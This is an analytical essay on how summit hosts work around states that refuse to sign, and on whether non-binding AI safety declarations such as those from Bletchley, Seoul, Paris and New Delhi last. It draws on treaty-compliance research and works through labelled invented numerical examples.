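# Chair's summaries, reframed agendas and dropped communiqués: do they help or hurt lasting agreement on AI safety?

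## What summit hosts do when a state will not agree

An international summit usually ends with a communiqué, a comprehensive text that all participating governments negotiate and endorse. At the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, the United States declined to sign the joint declaration. A year later, it joined more than 80 countries in signing one in New Delhi (MeriTalk, *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards*, 2026). By then India, the host, had changed the theme from AI "action" to AI "impact" and filled the text with voluntary initiatives.

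Refusals like the one in Paris are a recurring problem for meetings that work by consensus, which means adopting a text without a vote when no participant formally objects. A host has several ways to produce an outcome without getting every participant to accept one comprehensive text. Diplomats disagree about the worth of these consensus avoidance tactics. Governments first designed the AI summits, as TIME recalled, to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI, and such coordination is of little use unless it outlasts the meeting.

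### How a summit text is made

Sherpas (the personal representatives of heads of government) and their deputies draft most of what leaders sign. When delegations dispute a word, the drafters put it in square brackets, often next to the proposed alternatives, and much of the negotiation consists of removing the brackets. Emory Climate Hub's *Student Experience at COP* reproduces a draft from the 2024 UN climate conference in which negotiators were still choosing between a "gap in" adaptation finance and a "need for" it, after more than a decade of work on the subject.

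Peter Boehm, Canada's sherpa for six G7 summits, described the 2018 Charlevoix negotiation to Van Dusen in *Former G7 Sherpa Peter Boehm’s Kananaskis De-Brief*. The sherpas first agreed on seven single-topic statements, pending the leaders' approval. They left the communiqué for last so that Canada could issue it as its own statement if too much disagreement remained. After long meetings two weeks before the summit and two all-night sessions during it, the sherpas still disagreed on one phrase, "the rules-based international order", and took it to the leaders to resolve.

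The clearest written version of the rule that silence counts as assent is the UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), written for the months when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting in person. The Assembly's president sends every member the draft with a deadline at least 72 hours away. If nobody objects in time, the text is adopted, and members can still publish an "explanation of position" giving their own reading of it. A single objection breaks the silence, after which the president can send the draft back for more talks and try again with a revised version. IISD (2016) reported that in June 2016 one member state broke the silence on a draft about reviewing progress on the UN's 2030 development goals, and the consultations that followed did not produce an agreed solution.

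The same rule gives each participant a possible veto. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) describes how this works at the World Trade Organization, where any of 166 members can stop a decision. In 2024, a group of 126 members finished an investment agreement that would bind only themselves and asked the organization to add it to its rulebook. India refused because it objects to talks on new issues before older ones are settled to developing countries' satisfaction. India was the hold-out state, meaning a state whose refusal blocks a common text or leaves it without an important party. At the AI summits, other governments have signed despite a refusal, but the declaration went out without the country where much of the technology comes from.

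The strength of a state's veto depends partly on the chair. In the UN climate talks, according to the Global Observatory's *Chaos at COP* (2025), nearly everyone accepts that one party's opposition does not break consensus. An unhappy delegation puts its objection on the record and then steps aside. Presidents have sometimes gaveled decisions through while delegates were still asking to speak. At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil's presidency did this so quickly that Panama, Uruguay and Colombia protested that it had ignored them. The president suspended the session for about an hour and apologized when it resumed, but the decisions stood.

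### The host's options

A host who sees a refusal coming can choose among eight moves, and often combines several of them.

| Tactic | What the host does | Who has committed afterwards, and to what |
|---|---|---|
| Issue statements | Replaces the communiqué with short agreed texts, one per subject | Every participant, on the chosen subjects only |
| Chair's summary | Publishes an account of the meeting on its own authority | The host alone, unless others have separately approved the wording |
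| Issue-framing | Renames or redescribes the subject until more states can accept it | Every signatory, to the reworded and often weaker text |
| Recorded dissent | Keeps a disputed passage and states who, or how many, reject it | Everyone on the rest of the text; only the supporters on that passage |
| "Taking note" | Has the meeting acknowledge a document without endorsing it | Nobody, as far as the document's content goes |
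| Postponing the hard part | Gets agreement to go on negotiating | Every participant, to more talks |
| A vote | Lets a majority adopt the text | The states in favour; the body's rules decide whether the rest must follow |
| A smaller group | Proceeds with the willing | The members of the group only |

Canada used issue statements at the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis. Prime Minister Mark Carney asked for a series of short texts because a dispute over a subject such as Ukraine could have derailed a long one, and the United States endorsed each of them, Snyder and Smith reported. The governments agreed to a statement on wildfires that did not mention climate change. BBC's *Trade, a sudden exit, Middle East conflict* describes this as a success of the approach. It is also a clear example of issue-framing, because the governments agreed to cooperate on firefighting and put off the question of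 what causes the fires.

The chair's summary is the most flexible of these devices. *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch 2025) defines it as an overview in which the host may express views that not all participants share. It counts 22 at G7 and G8 summits up to 2024, the first in 1981. In every case the leaders also issued at least one agreed document, so a summary does not by itself mean that agreement has collapsed. But it has become the usual fallback when participants reach no formal consensus, as Roelf and Kihara (2025) observed after G20 finance ministers met in Cape Town. The South African host of that meeting said he was "not happy" to have nothing better.

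The verbs and quantifiers in a chair's summary need close reading. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) picked out the phrase "most members" in a 2025 statement by the host of a G20 finance meeting, who wrote that "most members" welcomed a report on development banks. The phrase signalled dissent without naming a dissenter. The line "G7 Leaders focused on economic developments", from the G7's *Chair's Summary* (2025) at Kananaskis, reports a conversation without promising anything. The status of that summary is a little unclear, because Boehm called it "agreed" although a chair's summary requires no agreement. A host can also announce work instead of describing a discussion. Colombia and many other countries pushed in Belém for a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the official decisions did not mention one. The conference's president, André Corrêa do Lago, announced that the Brazilian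 presidency would draw one up under its own authority.

When a summit document records dissent, readers have less to guess about the disagreement. In the 2017 G7 communiqué, quoted by WGBH (2017), the leaders wrote that the United States was "not in a position to join the consensus" on climate change and the Paris Agreement. India mixed two methods when it chaired the G20 in 2023. Its foreign ministers' meeting ended with a "Chair's Summary and Outcome Document" in which, according to the Deccan Chronicle, India singled out the two paragraphs on Ukraine that lacked consensus.

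The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001) defines both terms as expressing "neither approval nor disapproval". "Taking note" occurs six times in a late draft of the New Delhi text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), each time attached to an initiative such as a charter on access to AI or a playbook on infrastructure. A government could sign that text without taking on any obligations under the documents it noted. The same draft has blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries, which suggests the host expected to deal with any refusals by leaving those countries off the list.

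In November 2026, governments at a UN conference on weapons postponed an accord on lethal autonomous weapons. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible one by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but did not commit to the binding rules that the UN secretary-general and many countries wanted.

Hosts seldom call a vote, even where the rules allow one. WTO members have voted only a few times in 30 years, and Van den Bossche thinks this is sensible because an outvoted minority is unlikely to comply with a decision against its vital interests. Parties to the climate talks still use provisional rules of procedure because they have failed for three decades to agree on when to allow votes.

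The remaining option is an agreement among a smaller group. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, the EU and ten countries agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*. By mid-2026, rival groups had formed around the two leading AI powers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and 29 to the agreement setting up a Chinese-sponsored World AI Cooperation Organization. A small group can move faster, but it can also become a bloc. Inside an existing organization, it may still need every member's consent, as the 126 WTO members did.

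### Soft law

Most of what these meetings produce is soft law, meaning written international commitments that are not legally binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is now trying to define the category. Fife (2026) presented its drafting committee's work in June, in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. The committee provisionally settled on a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. It chose the words "as such" carefully, because an agreement of this kind can still have binding effects inside a country's own legal system. Some members pointed out that it can also count as evidence of how states interpret a treaty they have already signed.

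Nearly all international commitments on AI safety are soft law. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. It opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States had signed but not ratified it, and China was not listed.

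The convention's slow progress is one reason governments choose softer forms such as declarations, which need no parliamentary approval and take effect on the day of the summit. The other reason is political, because a host who insisted on legal obligations would probably lose US support at the outset. The US administration prefers voluntary arrangements at home. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke approvingly in New Delhi of Vice President Vance's effort in Paris to move the AI conversation "from safety to opportunity", MeriTalk reported. Scholars of compliance disagree about whether legal force makes states keep their word for longer.

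### Four tests of durability

A commitment can be soft and still last. Four tests help to tell.

*Renewal* requires participants to come back and recommit, or to extend the mandate. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel that informs it has a three-year mandate.

A commitment made at a summit may not survive a change of government. In 2016, while Barack Obama was in office, the G7 leaders promised to take the lead in carrying out the Paris climate agreement. About a year later, under his successor, the United States was the only member that did not join the G7 consensus on the agreement.

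Some institution has to keep working between summits. Canada created a Gender Equality Advisory Council for the G7 in 2018, and it has met every year since except 2020, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit*. But the same account finds little about gender equality in the agreed statements of 2025, so a body can keep meeting while governments lose interest in its subject.

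Whether an agreement affects behaviour is the hardest test to apply. Compliance, the match between conduct and commitment, is weak evidence because a state may have promised only what it already intended to do. The better measure is depth, which is how far the agreement requires states to act differently from how they would have acted without it. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 88 signatures, which shows wide participation but doesn't measure depth.

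### The case for these tactics and the case against

Defenders of these practices point first to the harm a public failure can do. In 2018 President Trump withdrew his support from the Charlevoix communiqué just after agreeing to it, and Boehm's team concluded that a chair's statement would have been better than a "tortuous" negotiation towards a text that might fall short. Yet officials carried on with the Charlevoix statements after Trump had gone, in some cases "to this day", as Boehm put it in 2025. On this view, a summit document mainly gives officials permission to keep meeting, and it can do that with little in it. Indirect wording also helps, because the next host can build on it.

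The argument is especially strong for AI. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. A strict safety text that both countries rejected would leave most frontier development untouched, however many others signed it. Changing a title and softening some verbs seems a small concession if it keeps the two countries in the talks. Kirton (2025), in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit*, judged Canada's results in this spirit, stressing that all members, including Trump's United States, had agreed to the texts.

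Critics answer that giving up a communiqué does more harm than it first appears. Bloomberg's *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018) recounts that when Boehm planned to use a chair's statement at Charlevoix, other governments insisted on a communiqué because it brings specific commitments and accountability. Without those, there is no common promise against which to judge a government later. The Atlantic Council saw the missing communiqué at Kananaskis as a stark illustration of the divisions within the G7, and called the language on Gaza "watered down". A member of the G7 Research Group's field team went further in Clean50's *Climate Diplomacy in an Age of Crisis*, writing that Carney "didn't even try to find consensus" on many of the most pressing issues. She had forecast the climate commitments in deliberately modest language, looking for wording on which agreement seemed possible.

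If a government learns that refusing one text gets it a milder one next year, it has good reason to refuse again, and other governments have less reason to push for the strong version. Meanwhile, the growing number of signatures looks like progress. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and critics called it too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

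Much of this dispute is about what would have happened otherwise. If the hold-out would never have accepted a stronger text, the host has given up little by offering a weaker one. If patient bargaining would have persuaded it, or if the other states would have bound themselves without it, the host has given up a stronger agreement to get one more signature. The other point of disagreement is whether governments later use the weak text as a first draft of something firmer or as a reason to stop.

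## What research says about whether non-binding agreements last

Most research on whether governments keep their international promises is about treaties, because treaties have signature dates and public membership lists. The findings are still relevant to summit declarations because few treaties are strongly enforced, so governments often keep them for reasons that would also apply to a non-binding text. A government may care about its reputation, its neighbours may be doing the same, or it would have behaved that way anyway. Scholars have spent decades trying to distinguish this last case from the others.

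### Why governments choose informal agreements

Informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, attributed their appeal to how little they publicly commit a government. A government that signs a treaty stakes the country's reputation on keeping it, which makes the promise more believable. An informal deal lets it move quickly, skip ratification, and change or abandon the terms more easily. Such deals can cover major issues, as when Washington and Moscow settled the Cuban missile crisis informally. AI declarations fit this account only partly, since leaders announce them as publicly as they can.

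*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) distinguishes three ways in which an agreement can be hard or soft. *Obligation* is how firmly the text binds the states that accept it. *Precision* is how clearly it sets out what they must do. *Delegation* is how much authority they give a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret and apply the rules. Hard law has all three, but states often prefer a softer mixture. A non-binding promise to publish safety test results by a fixed date, with an outside body checking them, would be soft in obligation only. A declaration of shared principles with no dates and no reviewer is soft in all three. A host who has to give up legal force could still try to keep precision and delegation.

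The legal label may matter less than lawyers tend to assume. *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (Raustiala 2008) discusses Andrew Guzman's comparison of hard law to a treaty written on special red paper, which everyone agrees to treat as a sign of seriousness. Governments can also show seriousness through the design of the agreement or by staking their reputation outside it, so the overall level of commitment matters more than the legal label. Raustiala agrees "to some degree" and made similar claims in a 2005 article on the form and substance of agreements.

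In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) offered four explanations for why governments negotiate a text for months and then declare that it doesn't bind them. The simplest, and in their view the least important, is coordination. When every state wants to follow the same rule as the others and none gains by departing from it, a published rule works whether or not it is binding, and a non-binding one takes less paperwork. This might be true of a common format for reporting AI incidents, but not of a limit on what companies may build, because a state could gain by ignoring the limit while others obeyed it.

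Their "loss avoidance" theory covers that harder kind of case. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may face retaliation. The injured state does not gain what the violator loses, and retaliating also hurts the state that does it. A more binding agreement therefore deters more violations, but each remaining violation does more harm to the group as a whole. On this theory, governments will choose soft law when they expect those extra losses to outweigh the benefit of preventing more violations. A non-binding text can then be sensible even for states that mean to keep it but are unsure they always can.

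The third explanation concerns rules that may become outdated. As Meyer (2009) pointed out in *Soft Law as Delegation*, amending a treaty is slow because every party effectively has a veto over the change. When the agreement is non-binding, a state with a strong interest in the subject can depart from the old rule with few consequences and see whether others follow. That is attractive for AI, where the technology changes faster than diplomats can renegotiate a text. But some states are much better placed than others to change a rule this way, and Meyer accepted that soft law gains efficiency but reduces equality between states. The American effort to move the summits "from safety to opportunity" looks like an example. One powerful government abandoned the earlier position, and a later host wrote a text closer to that government's new one.

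Guzman and Meyer's last category, which they call international common law, consists of non-binding interpretations that courts and organizations give of binding rules. It has little application to AI so far because there are hardly any binding international rules on AI to interpret.

All these theories treat informality as a solution that suits the participants. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, noted that scholarship on informal organizations has leaned heavily towards such explanations. Koremenos (2011) drew attention to a less flattering explanation from the legal scholar Cogan, that informal arrangements let authority follow differences in power that governments can't acknowledge formally. If a text is soft because one large state would accept nothing else, its softness isn't evidence that a soft text was best suited to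 the problem.

Declarations are best compared with real treaties, which often have end dates or let members leave. *(Re)discovering the continent* reports on a random sample of UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement has a finite duration, and about half have no provisions for settling disputes. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) found withdrawal clauses throughout treaty law. A legally binding AI agreement might well expire, or its most important member might withdraw after giving notice.

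### What a chair can change

Bargaining among many governments tends to stall because each has reason to hide how much it would concede. Tallberg (2009), in *Formal leadership*, argued that states respond by giving the chair powers that make agreement more likely but also let the chair favour the outcome it prefers. His main evidence came from the European Union, where member governments have taken turns holding the Presidency, which they made responsible for managing the agenda, brokering deals and representing the group. According to Tallberg, governments used the office's inside information and control of procedure to make negotiations more efficient and to shape who gained from them. His theory would predict moves like India's change of the summit theme.

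In a study of four UN cases, Blavoukos and Bourantonis linked the chair's room for manoeuvre to its mandate, its resources and the formal constraints on it, especially the decision-making rules. Under consensus, a host can decide what to put to the other delegations and when, but it can't outvote a delegation that objects.

It may still change that delegation's answer. The 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen broke down, and governments reached agreement a year later in Cancún. *The 'power of process'* argues that power and interests stayed largely constant in between, and that different management by the host and the UN explains much of the difference. This matters for the critics' case because it suggests that some refusals that look final are partly the result of a badly run meeting. But the comparison covers only two summits, and the delegates in Cancún remembered the earlier failure, which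 gave them more reason to agree. Getting governments to agree is also different from getting them to keep the agreement.

### High compliance and shallow promises

In the early 1990s, several scholars studied how states behave after signing agreements and found that they generally complied, even with little enforcement. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) traced most breaches to ambiguous treaty language, states' limited capacity, and social or economic changes outside governments' control, and few to deliberate cheating. It therefore recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party was doing. It described punishment as costly, divisive, and liable to set off rounds of retaliation. Critics called this approach the "managerial" school.

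The managerial view is encouraging for a summit host. If states mostly keep their word without threats, an agreement loses little by not being legally binding, and the priority is to keep everyone in a process where officials can sort out problems as they arise.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with international agreements but rejected the inference that enforcement matters little. In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces, so she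 can't judge the effect of the cuts without knowing how difficult the music was.

Governments choose which treaties to make and how demanding to make them, and they rarely spend years negotiating something they expect to break. A record of high compliance could therefore mean that states will keep any promise without enforcement, or that they only make promises that need none. The compliance scores that researchers give the G7 are ambiguous in the same way. So was Russia's performance under the Kyoto Protocol. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains that the protocol's 1990 baseline predated the collapse of the Soviet economy and its emissions.

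Downs and colleagues backed the argument with a model of two countries that trade with each other over many periods. Without a treaty, each sets a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut, but in any single period each gains more by keeping its own tariff up while the other cuts. The countries can sustain a treaty only if a cheat expects to lose at least as much from retaliation as it gains from cheating. As the promised cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper agreements need heavier punishment. With the numbers in the paper, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the harshest threat, ending cooperation forever after one violation, can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. A mutual limit on training dangerous AI models would have the same structure if each government feared that the other would secretly continue.

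The model shows that depth and enforcement could go together. To find evidence that they do, Downs and colleagues reviewed American arms control agreements since 1945 and found many of them shallow. SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, ended up as a non-binding commitment. Guzman and Meyer recount that President Carter signed it but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that the Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not revive the attempt. Reagan nevertheless promised to respect the limits as long as Moscow did, and both sides did so for several years. The commitment thus survived a change of president and a bad period in relations between the two countries. But it's doubtful that it changed much, because the limits allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, in line with what both militaries were already planning.

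Another of their cases resembles the choice facing a summit host. In negotiations on Mediterranean pollution, governments reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and they provided no way to enforce the weak targets that remained. Pollution increased, even though the process had looked like a success and many scholars admired it as an example of experts bringing governments together.

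Trade agreements moved in the opposite direction, toward stronger enforcement. Under the old GATT trade agreement, either party to a dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. When governments negotiated deeper cuts in trade barriers and founded the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they reversed the rule so that a ruling would stand unless every member agreed to reject it. Downs and colleagues doubted that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without this protection against cheating. By changing the default, the negotiators removed the veto and ended up with a stronger agreement.

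Agreements can be enforced without a court. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Managerial scholars credited openness. Downs and colleagues replied that a port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Openness and the threat of detention were probably both needed. Blacklisting in finance likewise depends on someone first finding out who has broken the rules.

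This argument has weak points, some of which Downs and colleagues acknowledged. They chose prominent counterexamples to the managerial view and did not claim that these were typical. Their estimates of what states would have done without a treaty are crude. A few arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement, and the explanation that the Soviet system was collapsing is plausible but convenient. They also conceded that new ideas, technology, prices and domestic political change have led to more cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A summit with no power to punish anyone might still help an idea to spread, although nobody knows much about how to produce such shifts on purpose.

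### Do commitments change what states do?

To judge whether a promise changed behaviour, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Two political scientists tried to work this out from the same data and came to opposite conclusions.

The data concern Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports or interest on foreign loans. Each member decides whether and when to accept. Acceptance is legally binding and permanent, but the Fund offers no direct reward for it and seldom punishes a breach, so in practice it resembles a voluntary pledge.

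Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. She compared countries that had accepted Article VIII with those that had not, controlling for a range of economic conditions and the time since each country last imposed restrictions. In her central estimate, a country had an 87% probability of restricting payments without the commitment and a 69% probability with it, all else equal. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had lifted its restrictions. After five years free of restrictions, the probabilities were 5.8% without the commitment and 3.5% with it, and a year later the effect had almost disappeared.

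Her explanation is that a government which has just opened up has to convince investors that it won't go back. If it makes a public legal promise, going back would do more damage to its reputation. After some years the promise matters less, because officials have dismantled the old system of controls and businesses have adjusted. If she is right, a commitment needs to hold only through the fragile early period to have lasting results.

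She also found that governments were much more likely to accept or break the obligation if others in their region did the same. Countries with a strong domestic rule of law complied better, while democracy itself made no visible difference. Legal commitment alone did not guarantee compliance. The Dominican Republic was committed for all 31 years of the study and had restrictions in place every year.

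von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at what the signatories had been doing before they signed. About four years ahead of signature, the share of them with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. In those four years their conduct was already statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had signed. The Fund's own practice helps to explain this, since it usually encouraged members to remove their restrictions first and urged them to accept the obligation afterwards. To a large extent, the signature recorded a change that had already taken place.

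She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. Any difference in health might come from the drug or from whatever led some patients to choose it. Simmons had controlled for differences she could measure, such as growth and the balance of payments. But a government's attachment to open markets is hard to measure, and it probably affects both whether the government signs and whether it imposes restrictions.

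Her method handles this with linked equations. In simplified form, a state's inclination to sign is the sum of measured factors and an unmeasured part, μ. Its inclination to impose restrictions, modeled separately for signatories and non-signatories, is the sum of measured factors and another unmeasured part, ε. If μ and ε are unrelated, an ordinary comparison of signatories with non-signatories gives the treaty's effect correctly. If they are negatively correlated, the states keenest to sign are also the least inclined to restrict, and the ordinary comparison mistakes the effect of the states' own attitudes for an effect of the treaty. Von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 among signatories. The estimate for non-signatories was also negative, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

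She then estimated how an average non-signatory would have behaved if it had signed. Signing would have made it 13 percentage points less likely to impose new restrictions in the first year after it lifted earlier ones, but would have had almost no effect from the second year on. Depending on the year, selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect that the ordinary method had found.

Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They granted that selection was a serious problem but argued that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and still hold them to it later, so evidence that it attracts such states is not evidence that it fails to constrain them. They also criticized von Stein's estimator for its strong statistical assumptions and argued that selection bias explained little of the gap between her results and the earlier ones.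 Neither side clearly won the dispute, and Simmons wrote in a later review of compliance research that almost all studies of treaties' influence face the selection problem and that the available remedies are highly imperfect.

Both sides studied a binding commitment, and neither compared it with a non-binding version, so the results can't show how much less effective a summit declaration is because it is non-binding. They do suggest modest expectations, since even on the more generous estimate, a permanent legal obligation had a large effect for only a few years.

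Von Stein also drew a less bleak conclusion than her numbers alone suggest. She thought the Fund usefully prepared countries to join and kept out those that weren't ready. Joining took effort, so investors could infer something about a government's intentions from the fact that it had joined. Signing a declaration that the host has softened until everyone can sign it gives no such evidence. A signature from a government that had first passed a safety law, or opened its leading laboratories to inspectors, would be better evidence of future conduct than dozens of signatures that required no effort.

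A change of government can also affect whether a country keeps its commitments, even legal ones. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) showed that partisan shifts in a country's executive, to the left or to the right, affected whether it complied with legal commitments to integrate capital markets.

### Depth against participation

If deep agreements need enforcement and some states will not accept it, one answer is to leave those states out. Downs and colleagues suggested that this might be why many deep agreements have few members and large ones tend to be shallow. The remaining members can set a higher standard and enforce it, which may more than make up for the smaller membership. They said they did not know whether governments must sometimes choose between dealing with a problem and building a community of states around it.

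An example with invented numbers helps show what the answer depends on. Suppose an agreement's yearly effect is the share of the risk its members control, times its depth, times its compliance rate, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that each agreement has a fixed chance, *s*, of surviving from one year to the next. Its average life is then 1/(1 − *s*) years, counting the first.

| Invented agreement | Share of risk | Depth | Compliance | Effect per year | Yearly survival | Average life | Total effect |
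|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and shallow | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 95% | 20 years | 1.8 |
| Deep, without a state holding 30% of the risk | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.448 | 70% | 3.3 years | 1.5 |
| Deep, without states holding 90% of the risk | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 70% | 3.3 years | 0.2 |

While both are in force, the deep agreement that covers 70% of the risk does about five times as much each year as the broad one. But the broad one does slightly more over its lifetime because it lasts six times as long. This result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the deep agreement's chance of surviving each year rose from 70% to just over 75%, it would do more in total.

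Over the first five years, the deep agreement produces about 1.2 and the broad one 0.4, and the broad agreement does not catch up until its thirty-fifth year. That delay might be acceptable for a slow problem, but a lead that takes more than three decades to appear has little value for AI, where both the technology and the balance between companies and countries can change within months.

Which states stay out matters just as much. The last row of the table describes a deep text that both the United States and China reject. If risk is measured by the UN panel's estimate of supercomputing power, which is only a rough stand-in, this text does less than the shallow one even in its best year. If only the United States, with its 75%, stayed out, the deep text would cover a quarter of the risk and produce 0.16 a year, which is more than the shallow text, though its lifetime total would be only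 about 0.5. A host therefore has good reason to go ahead without a middle-sized country, but faces a harder decision when about to lose the United States.

The multiplication wrongly treats the factors as independent. In the tariff model, a deeper agreement makes cheating more tempting, so compliance should fall unless enforcement rises too. A powerful outsider can also shorten an agreement's life, for instance by taking business from members until some leave. Depth can also change over time. If governments used the broad text as a first draft and doubled its depth from the start of its life, its total would be 3.6, but if they treated it as final, the total would stay at 1.8 or less. Defenders and critics of these tactics disagree about which of these happens, and resolving that requires evidence on what governments did after signing.

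### The selection problem

Hosts don't drop communiqués at random, so such evidence is easy to misread. Canada took precautions at its 2018 and 2025 summits because it expected disputes. Meetings without a communiqué are mostly those where governments already disagreed strongly.

Another invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison could be. Suppose there are 100 summits with severe disagreement and 100 with mild disagreement. Cooperation continues after 30% of the severe cases and 80% of the mild ones, whether or not the host drops the communiqué. Hosts drop it at 90 of the severe summits and 10 of the mild ones. Cooperation then continues after 35 of the 100 summits without a communiqué and 75 of the 100 with one. A simple comparison would suggest that dropping the communiqué lowers the rate of continued cooperation by 40 percentage points, even though it has no effect in this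 example.

The error can also make these tactics look more effective than they are. Officials may keep working on a short statement for years because they chose a subject on which everyone already agreed. A small group of willing states will usually comply well for the same reason that von Stein's signatories did. And when a former hold-out signs a reworded text, the new wording may have persuaded it to return, or the host may have changed the text to match that government's existing position.

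One informative comparison tracks a government's conduct for several years before it signs, as von Stein did, to see whether anything changes afterwards. Another compares meetings like Copenhagen and Cancún, where the states wanted much the same things but the organizers ran the meetings differently. Violations are also worth studying. Downs and colleagues expected them to be less distorted by selection than treaties are, because agreements that tempt states to cheat will show up among the breaches even if such agreements are rare. The AI summits began only in 2023, which leaves little time for any of this, so much of the evidence has to come from the longer records in climate, finance and health.

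## Bletchley and Seoul: one broad declaration and several narrower texts

Some products of the first two AI summits have lasted better than others, though the record is only three years long. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. The summits produced several texts with different groups of supporters, rather than fitting everything into one communiqué, so a government that disliked one text could still accept another.

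| Text | Who accepted it | Its most specific promise |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and meet again in 2024 |
| Chair's statement on a science report | 29 countries, including China, and the EU | Support an expert report before the next summit |
| Chair's statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Plan to invest in public testing and share the results |
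| Seoul Declaration and its annex | The same ten countries and the EU | Work towards a network of AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries, without China, and the EU | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit |

### What the Bletchley texts asked, and of whom

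At Bletchley, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they accepted few duties. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories resolved to cooperate on research and to develop national policies that could differ according to their circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but only in ways that suited the context. The only promise with a date was to meet again the following year. The declaration is soft on all three measures that Abbott and Snidal proposed (obligation, precision and delegation).

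On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government published the outcome as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). *Safety Testing* lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, as well as companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The governments recognized that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models (those at or beyond the level of the most advanced available) both before and after release. They planned to invest in public testing capacity, work towards common methods, and share results with other countries where a company would deploy the model.

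Despite its title, this document was more than the host's account of a meeting. It named the participants and set out what they planned to do, so in practice it was an agreement among a small group. China was not in the group, but the statement does not show that China refused to join. The governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests", so the UK may never have asked China to join.

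The UK described the outcome more strongly than the testing statement did. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. But the testing statement contains no promise by any company to hand over a model, and it does not specify when testers would get access or how much they would see. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to give the UK's new AI Safety Institute access to their systems before release had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

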